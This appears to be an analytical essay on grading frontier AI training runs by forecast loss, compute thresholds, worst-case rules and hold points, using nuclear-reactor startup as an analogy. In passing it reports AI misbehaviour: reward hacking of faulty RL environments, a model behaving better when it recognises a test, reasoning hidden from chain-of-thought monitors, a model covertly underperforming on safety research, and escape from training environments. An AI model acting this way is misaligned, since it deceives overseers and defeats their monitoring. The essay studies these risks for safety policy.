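None of these necessarily makes the model less capable after RL. Ivanov gives an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite however capable it is.

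A poor loss also does a company almost no commercial harm, since customers never use the loss directly. By contrast, Kaplan says a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results, and auditors would have a better chance of detecting a lie. This probably overstates how hard the index is to manipulate, because a company can also get a low score by testing a strong model without good prompts and tools. Test settings already vary in Anthropic's comparison, which tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

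The risk of gaming is greatest when a limit binds several rival developers. A developer that forecasts loss only to plan its own precautions has little reason to distort the forecast, unless the precautions are so expensive that someone in the company wants a lower grade.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models more dangerous. Companies would build smaller pretrained models and apply much more RL, and might even move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks heavy RL carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers didn't intend. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If a reward is flawed, strong optimisation can teach the model to exploit it, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

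Kaplan also published scores from an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained in the same batch, where higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, at 2.67. He takes this as early evidence that models with stronger pretraining learn more of what alignment training is meant to teach them. But he acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the audit.

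Even if these scores are accurate, they don't test the main claim, that a limit on loss would backfire, because they compare large and small pretrained models after similar later training. A proper test would compare a small model given a great deal of RL with an equally capable large model given less. The evidence about faulty environments is more relevant, though better environments might fix that problem without any change in pretraining.

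### A hazard that does follow loss

One specific danger of lower loss is that a model may be able to do important reasoning without writing it down. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to read this chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. This monitoring works less well if the chain of thought leaves out important reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect measures of this risk: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Lower pretraining loss and some architecture changes improved the first, while RL and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models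 to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without written reasoning. The post asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship between the two for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

The best argument for tying a limit on loss to progress in monitoring is that, as loss falls, models become more capable and need closer supervision, but one of the main ways of supervising them becomes less reliable. This relationship also gives a developer something fairly definite to forecast before a run. It could predict the loss from small models and then estimate, from its earlier models, how long a problem the new one will be able to solve silently.

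Kaplan accepts much of this. According to 机器之心, he acknowledges that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning on request better than earlier Claude models could. He responds that the monitoring models will also improve with better pretraining, and that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted would be riskier overall. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough to establish whether monitors will keep pace.

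Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure overall capability after all training, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Independent evaluators working inside the companies, with access similar to employees', would check the results on unreleased models.

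These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they all require a model that already exists. A developer can use them to decide whether to release a model or let it help with research. To grade a run before it starts, the developer would have to forecast them, which raises all the same difficulties as forecasting task performance. Loss is the only measure on Kaplan's list that has a good record of being predicted from much smaller models.

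### Ranking runs by loss

Ranking models requires less information than identifying their specific hazards. A developer might not know what a planned model will be able to do, but still know that it will be more capable than the last one and deserves stricter precautions. Anthropic's 2026 figures, as 机器之心 reports them, allow a rough test of this.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
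| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the exception, the August internal model scores 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. This is a good result, but ranking the models by date would have worked nearly as well, because they all come from one company within about half a year and the later stages of training were improving over the same months.

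The ranking by loss fails when later training differs a lot. Among the four older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of o1 and o3 by loss but behind them by score.

Even where loss ranks the models in the right order, it is hard to tell from the size of a drop in loss how much the score will rise. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, the score rose by 6.9 points while loss fell six times as much.

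These figures also indicate that most of the uncertainty in a grade would come from RL rather than from the forecast of pretraining loss. Across the seven models, a fall of 0.001 in loss went with a rise of about 0.7 points in the score. If Anthropic could forecast its loss to within 0.2 per cent, as Marin did for Delphi, the error would be about 0.0005, or roughly a third of a point in the score. RL added 10 points to the Claude Sonnet models and 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. A developer would therefore gain little from a more precise loss forecast, and much more from a reliable way to estimate what its RL will add.

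Hazard also differs from capability. In Kaplan's audit the models with the strongest pretraining behaved best, while the OpenAI research suggests such models are harder to supervise. O'Shei makes the more basic point that no one can tell from loss what a model will do once it has access to other software. Still, a more capable model could generally do more damage in the wrong hands, so capability is a reasonable first basis for ranking models by hazard, at least for misuse.

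A developer could use loss to set a minimum grade. If a planned run is forecast to reach a lower loss than any model the company has tested, it would get at least the strictest grade that any of those models received, and probably a stricter one. If it is forecast to reach the same loss as an earlier model but with more RL, it would start from the earlier model's grade, and the RL could only raise it. A high forecast loss would not by itself justify a low grade, because o3 looked unremarkable on that measure. The minimum grade would give a developer a reason to tighten security and improve monitoring before the run, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to build a filter for questions about pathogens.

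## Grading by inputs and worst cases when no forecast is available

Two existing practices count against Premise 2, the claim that nobody can set precautions for a run without knowing which dangerous capabilities it will produce. Governments attach duties to training runs based on how much compute they use, regardless of what the resulting models can do. And in 2025 Anthropic applied strict safeguards to a model without having established that it needed them.

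### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that something unusual about its model makes it safe. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

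California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any fine-tuning, RL or other material changes the developer makes later. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model intending to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the model exists.

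Pretraining a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token. The EU would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, but the model would fall far below California's threshold.

Crossing California's threshold has fairly mild consequences. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only publish a high-level report. The law varies how much a company must disclose but sets no standards for the precautions themselves.

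SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before they started training any model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost more than $100 million. Neither requirement depended on what the model would be able to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

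Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September he told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include mandatory baseline standards and independent testing at every stage of training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice had become law.

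### Arguments over counting operations

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can find out before training if a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The EU's law notes that developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross its compute threshold, because they have to allocate computing power in advance. A compute count also doesn't depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, so nobody can lower it by testing a model badly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the clear, narrow scope that compute and revenue thresholds give California's law, but says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

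The main objection is that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of about 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the results are averaged. At the lower rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about ten months later. If the factor were three, the same drop would take a little over two years. The post deals with catching up, which may be easier than reaching a new level first, and it leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates.

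A threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, points out that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more models above California's threshold. Some of those might be no more dangerous than models already in wide use. A fixed threshold could therefore include more harmless models over time while missing more dangerous ones.

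California gives operations used in RL the same weight as those used in pretraining, but the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that the two kinds can have very different effects. Improvements that involve no training, such as better prompts and tools, add nothing to the count.

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* also raises the concern that developers might use better data or a more efficient architecture to design models that fall just below the EU's compute threshold but are no safer. This would defeat the purpose of the rule even if every developer reported its compute honestly.

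Some critics would grade models by what they do. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s new roadmap for frontier AI policy* says that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report proposing a framework for the state's policy, found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad. On the law firm's reading, a small model that helped to design malware would attract scrutiny, while a large one used only for business analytics might not. Grading models this way is closer to the actual hazard, but adversarial testing needs a model to test, so most of the evidence would arrive too late for a grade assigned before the run.

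### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. He said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the training takes. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

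The statement covers most of the models but not all. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He suspects that the models below the threshold include several versions of Opus, a smaller model.

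Nesov previously guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in their initial training, and now considers a figure about a quarter as large. Part of the revision concerns the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can perform more 8-bit operations than 16-bit ones in the same time, but California's definition counts both equally. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of four, compute does poorly on the state's third criterion, external verification. Developers usually keep their figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would help its competitors.

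A single run is also a small part of a frontier company's compute spending. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Simon Willison quotes. Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

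As a rough comparison, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic's spending in that one quarter would pay for about 70 such runs. Some of the money goes on serving customers, but 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that experiments, synthetic data (training text written by other models) and RL still need enormous amounts of compute. The EU's law mentions synthetic data as part of the cumulative count, but California's definition does not.

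Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If so, a run below California's threshold could be as hazardous as any in the world. A very large run would still deserve caution, but low compute alone would not justify a low hazard grade. Pretraining loss tracks capability better than compute does, but it also fails to capture capability gained through RL.

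McCandlish says that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the rules to companies that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These tests would spare small companies and academic groups, but they would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability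 threshold might eventually make sense.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would probably help for a while, though for less than a year if the forum post's estimates are right. A threshold that regulators kept lowering could still help them decide which runs to examine more closely, but they would need another basis for choosing the precautions.

### Assuming the worst credible outcome

A developer who can't predict what a run will produce could place it in the stricter class unless they have good evidence that it doesn't belong there. The Department of Energy similarly gives unlisted radioactive substances a strict default threshold. The EU's presumption also works this way, since a developer whose training run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must argue for an exception.

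Anthropic applied such a rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's earlier models had been at ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

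In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitely reached the threshold that requires those protections. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with the stricter protections.

The company's published tests show why it was uncertain. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The improvement was substantial, but a better plan doesn't show that somebody could carry it out.

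ASL-3 added protections against theft and misuse. More than 100 security controls made the model's weights harder to steal, including limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems, which matter because weight files are so large. The measures against misuse included classifiers, smaller models that check conversations for dangerous requests and answers about weapons.

The security controls are good evidence against premise 2, because they would protect a model with almost any dangerous ability. The classifiers are weaker evidence, because someone had to identify biological weapons as a danger before Anthropic could guard against them. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could give serious help with such a weapon, but it avoided having to predict this by assuming the worst.

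Some problems don't involve a dangerous request. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. Classifiers of this kind would not help with these problems, so a developer would have to rely on general measures such as close monitoring and restricted access.

Anthropic also made its decision after training Opus 4, so the example doesn't show that the same rule would work before a run. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 protections, and that it was already preparing them. Anthropic based this forecast of the class on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, and it gave the company time to prepare the safeguards. Such a specific forecast would have been far harder for an ability that earlier models had not begun to show.

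### Results that scientists can reasonably anticipate

US policy on dangerous pathogen research has faced a similar difficulty, because experiments can unintentionally make a virus more dangerous. A federal policy published in May 2024 covered two categories of research. Category 1 was work on listed pathogens and toxins with any of nine kinds of outcome, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it resist treatment. Category 2 was work that made a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic.

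Whether an experiment belonged in either category depended partly on whether scientists could "reasonably anticipate" such an outcome. Under the policy, this meant that relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of it. They did not have to be confident it would happen, but a technically possible outcome did not count if it was highly unlikely.

This is less strict than Anthropic's rule. If experts think an experiment has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible virus, they might well call that highly unlikely and keep the experiment out of the stricter category, even though they could not rule the outcome out. The policy also didn't give a number for "non-trivial", so two panels could agree on the probability and still classify the same experiment differently.

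An accident with mousepox shows how hard it is to judge what was foreseeable. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system molecule to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and many that had been vaccinated. Two other Australian scientists, Müllbacher and Lobigs, replied in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001) that earlier research had pointed to this result. As with emergent capabilities, somebody found the explanation in existing evidence after the event, so it is unclear whether a review panel would have found it beforehand.

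The 2024 policy required researchers to keep reassessing their work after the first classification. If a project unexpectedly fell into one of the categories, they had to refer it to their institution's review body, which would involve the federal agency funding the work. The agency then had to approve a plan for managing the project's risk.

Individual grants have sometimes set more precise conditions. In 2016, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told EcoHealth Alliance, a research group, that if certain engineered coronaviruses grew more than ten times as well as the original strain, it had to stop its experiments with them and send the agency its data. NIH later accused the group of failing to report such a result promptly, which the group denied. Even a numerical trigger depends on somebody noticing the result and reporting it in time.

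The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. The order also allowed penalties of up to five years without federal research funding. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

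The order instead defined the research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. An experiment could qualify because of its purpose or its result. The definition no longer depended on what experts could reasonably anticipate.

In AI training, the "seek" part of this test would miss a lot, because a company that trains a model to write better software usually isn't trying to make it good at hacking, even if it expects some improvement. The "achieve" part would cover the finished model, but only after somebody had tested it. The older wording suits a training run better because experts could judge a dangerous result reasonably likely even if the developer didn't want it.

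### When strict precautions pay for themselves

How likely a danger must be before strict precautions are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose they cost 10 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the run turned out to be dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, the expected benefit is 1,000p, and the precautions pay for themselves when

1,000p > 10

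or when p is above 1 per cent. A developer could therefore be 98 per cent sure that a run was safe and still have good reason to take the precautions.

If the precautions work only half the time, the expected benefit is 500p and the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent. Costs also vary between precautions. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that a version of their classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. A developer can estimate such a cost fairly well before a run, but the loss is much harder to estimate.

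For this calculation, the developer only needs to know whether the probability of the danger is above 1 per cent, which is easier to forecast than the exact probability. If every serious estimate lies between 3 and 20 per cent, the experts' disagreement doesn't change the decision.

The method is less helpful when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one group of experts puts the probability at 0.2 per cent and another at 4 per cent. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 2.1 per cent, which would justify the precautions, but giving the first group nine times as much weight lowers the average to 0.58 per cent, which would not. Past runs are little help in choosing the weights, because the new run is supposed to go beyond them.

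The size of the loss is uncertain too. If the loss were 100, the precautions would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were at least 10 per cent, but if it were 100,000, a chance of 0.01 per cent would be enough. Somebody who believes that a run could cause human extinction might use a much larger figure, and then almost any probability would justify almost any precaution. The Department of Energy avoids this problem by calculating a dose for a person at a fixed distance. AI developers have no comparable convention for deciding which disasters are credible enough to count.

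### Putting every large run in the top class

If nobody can rule out danger for any large run, a worst-case rule will put all large runs in the top class, and a developer can't use it to decide which ones deserve more attention. That is a serious objection to the rule as a method of grading, but the precautions may still be justified.

Suppose that 4 of 100 large runs would be dangerous without strict precautions, and that the costs are the same as before. An imperfect grading method selects 10 runs for strict precautions, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones.

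| Policy | Cost of precautions | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict precautions for all 100 runs | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict precautions for the 10 runs picked out | 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| Perfect grading, with strict precautions for 4 runs | 40 | 4,000 | 3,960 |

Treating every run as dangerous does slightly better than the imperfect method, because missing one dangerous run loses as much value as taking precautions on 100 safe ones. But if precautions subtract 30 units per run, the net benefit of applying them to all 100 runs falls to 1,000, while the imperfect method still yields 2,700. Grading therefore matters most for burdensome precautions, such as keeping a model away from customers for months. A developer might reasonably apply lighter precautions to every large run.

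A rule of this kind can still treat models differently if there is enough evidence to exclude some dangers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but gave Sonnet 4 only the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level above the one it was given. Anthropic based both judgements on tests of the finished models.

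Before a run, the evidence would have to come from earlier models. A developer might argue that a planned model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one it has already tested thoroughly, because the new model will be trained with no more compute, on similar data and with the same RL. This could justify a lower grade for a repeat of an old run or for a small experiment. But a frontier run is meant to produce a model more capable than any the developer has tested, so the developer usually can't make this argument for the runs that cause the most concern.

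## Hold points during training

Premise 1, that precautions must be fixed before a run begins, would be false if a developer could start with moderate precautions, stop at set stages to test the model, and add stricter precautions if the tests showed they were needed. Engineers call such a stage a hold point, where work stops until someone confirms that a specified condition has been met. The first start-up of a nuclear reactor is a useful example because operators begin without knowing exactly how much fuel will sustain a chain reaction, and adding too much could be disastrous.

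### Starting a reactor for the first time

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which go on to split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows.

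Operators place a small neutron source in or near the core, so that new chains keep starting. If the source supplies S neutrons in each generation, the total settles at

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k)

The fuel therefore multiplies the source by M = 1/(1 − k), which means that

1/M = 1 − k

As operators add fuel, k rises towards 1 and 1/M falls towards zero. They can't observe k directly, but they can count neutrons. They divide the count before the first step by the count after each later one, plot the ratio against the amount of fuel, and extend the line to zero to estimate where the reactor will become critical. Then they add only a small part of the fuel that the plot suggests they still need, count again and redraw the line. (If the core was already multiplying the source a little at the first count, every ratio is too large by the same factor, but the line reaches zero in the same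 place.)

The same plot works when operators raise k by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a training handbook, gives the counts in this table. The values in the last column come from extending a straight line through each reading and the one before it.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Neutrons counted per second | 1/M | Predicted critical point (inches) |
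|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The handbook's answer for the critical point is about 13 inches. The estimate from the first two readings is 22 inches, so an operator who trusted it and withdrew the rods 18 inches in one movement would have gone well past the critical point. After one more small step, the estimate is nearly right.

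Operators also have to wait between steps, and they wait longest near criticality, where an error would matter most. According to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from the same handbook, the neutron count usually takes a minute or two to settle at its new level, but takes longer as the reactor gets closer to criticality.

*Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) reviews the start-up of six unusual reactor designs. Operators plotted 1/M for all six. After the fuel is loaded, a start-up plan continues through a series of hold points at rising power, temperature and pressure. At each one, engineers test equipment while the power is too low for safety to depend on it, and confirm that the equipment is ready for the next level.

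Engineers mispredicted the critical mass of Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor because their computer models did not properly account for nitrogen in the fuel blocks and boron in some graphite blocks. The operators found the actual critical mass by approaching it in steps.

The warning sign can mislead. At Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in the United States, one 1/M plot curved downwards, so extending its early part would have overestimated how far the reactor was from critical. Engineers found that control rods near the middle and the edge of the core were inserted to different depths, so detectors outside the core did not show the true power. They then restricted how operators could move the rods.

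Reactor operators can tolerate errors like these for three reasons. The neutron count rises well before the danger arrives, and theory gives the value of 1/M at which to expect it. Each step is too small to take the reactor from a safe reading past the critical point. Finally, every reactor in the review had a control system that could shut down an accidental chain reaction.

### Whether training meets the same conditions

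Pretraining loss is a little like a neutron count, in that developers can measure it throughout a run and it usually changes smoothly. But there is no theory that predicts the loss at which a model becomes dangerous, as there is for predicting that a nuclear system becomes critical when 1/M reaches zero.

Tests of specific abilities measure the danger more directly, but they don't always give a warning. They would have given a warning for the difficult exams that Du and colleagues studied, but not for the individual questions that Baherwani and colleagues' models learned to answer between one checkpoint and the next. A long cyberattack requires many abilities, so some early sign of progress is more likely. A developer might still miss the danger if only one hard step prevents the model from finishing.

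Evaluators may be able to create a warning sign when a model would otherwise show none. Reactor operators need a neutron source because a core far from criticality otherwise produces too few neutrons for their detectors to count. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints similarly produce a measurable score from a model that would score zero without help. Suppose that after a sixteenth of the planned training compute, a model can finish a simulated attack half the time if evaluators complete the first 80 per cent of it. After a quarter of the compute, it succeeds as often when they complete only the first 50 per cent. If the help required keeps falling by 30 percentage points with each fourfold rise in compute, the model will need 20 per cent at the end of the planned run and none at about two and a half times the planned compute.

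The developer could then finish the run as planned but treat a larger one as dangerous. Nobody has shown that the method works for a dangerous ability, and the line could bend downwards, as it did at Fort St. Vrain.

The second condition, small steps, is easy to meet in principle because a developer can save a checkpoint after any update to the weights. The time and money that testing takes limit the number of holds.

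Stopping is easy too, because the developer can save a checkpoint, halt the computers and resume later without losing progress. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, which cost about $140 million, would last about 96 days on 30,000 chips. A four-week hold would leave about $40 million of computing time idle unless the company found other work for the chips. That is more than a quarter of the run's cost, but a tiny part of Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute.

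Stopping a run does not make the model safe, however. Inserting control rods ends a reactor's chain reaction, but a model keeps every ability it has learned when its developer halts training, and a thief could copy the weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes this point about any powerful model that a company stores, even if nobody is using it. A model may also do harm during RL if it has access to software tools and finds a way out of the simulated tasks. Training therefore meets the third condition only if the developer has already secured the weights and isolated the training environment.

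### How far apart to put the holds

Developers have often proposed to test a model whenever its compute has grown by some factor. If the factor is four and the last hold before the end comes at a quarter of the planned compute, the developer will spend the other three quarters without stopping again. In general, for a factor r, the share left after that hold is

1 − 1/r

The table shows this share for several factors, along with the number of holds between the first 1 per cent of the run and its end.

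| Growth in compute between holds | Compute spent after the last intermediate hold | Number of intermediate holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 75% | 3 |
| 2 times | 50% | 6 |
| 1.25 times | 20% | 20 |
| 1.1 times | 9% | 48 |

Each further gain in ability takes more compute than the last, so the share of compute left in a run does not equal the share of ability left to gain. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, with α at 0.3, a model that scores 20 per cent after a quarter of the compute would score about 35 per cent at the end, and one that scores 0.5 per cent would reach 3 per cent. The second increase is much smaller in points, but it is a sixfold rise in the success rate, from a level that a small test could easily miss.

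A checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to look weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, because it has not had the small updates that usually finish pretraining. Developers can correct for some of the difference by copying the checkpoint, giving the copy a short series of these updates, and testing it.

It might be better to pause training first when the loss falls below that of the last fully tested model, and then after each further tenth of the planned compute. Counting holds from the start of the run wastes many of them on checkpoints weaker than models the company has already tested.

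### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations, so a run with three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient would count as a ninefold increase.

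The early policy also included a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous capability threshold. Together, this buffer and the fourfold interval between tests addressed the problem of overshooting. If the tests flag any model within a factor of six of the threshold, a model that passes has less than a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach it. After a fourfold increase, it would still have less than two thirds, so the next tests would flag it before it crossed the threshold.

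This is close to what reactor operators do, but it works only if somebody can tell from a test result how much more compute would make the model dangerous. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

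Anthropic kept the fourfold interval at that point but extended the three-month interval to six months, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new risks, and required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

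Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a further analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines depend on dates, on how the company uses a model and on its own judgement, whereas the older rule depended on compute.

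Anthropic can still test checkpoints, and says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, but its reporting schedule no longer sets a point during a run by which outsiders can expect a test. In the policy, Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This makes any hold point harder to set, because someone has to define the condition for continuing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities and tendencies with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

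### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

Europe has kept the idea of testing at set points. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers of the most advanced models to choose, describe and justify "trigger points" across a model's whole life. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses when it runs, or what tools it can use.

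At each trigger point the developer runs a lighter evaluation, which could be fully automated. If the result is worrying, the developer can test more widely or in more depth, or begin a full risk assessment. At a minimum, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market.

Allowing several kinds of trigger avoids one weakness of the fourfold rule. A developer could set a trigger at the start of RL, or when a model first gets internet access, even if neither adds much compute. But developers choose the trigger points themselves, and a poor choice could leave long gaps between them. A trigger point also isn't necessarily a hold, because the measure that creates it doesn't require training to wait for the result.

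The Code requires developers to define tiers of risk and describe in advance, at a high level, which safeguards they would need on reaching each one. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer can use it to start early on safeguards that take a long time to build, then use the trigger points to check the estimate.

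The earlier an ability appears, the more notice a hold gives. In the 96-day run, a warning at the quarter mark would come on about day 24. If training continued and the new safeguard took 120 days to build, the finished model would have to wait 48 days for it. If the same warning came on the last day, the wait would be 120 days.

### How a hold can miss danger

Passing a test at the end of pretraining is weak evidence about the finished model, because much of a model's ability may come from RL, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests. For the same reason, compute is a poor guide to where the later hold points should go. It would make more sense to test before RL, at intervals during it, and again whenever the developer introduces a new kind of task or tool.

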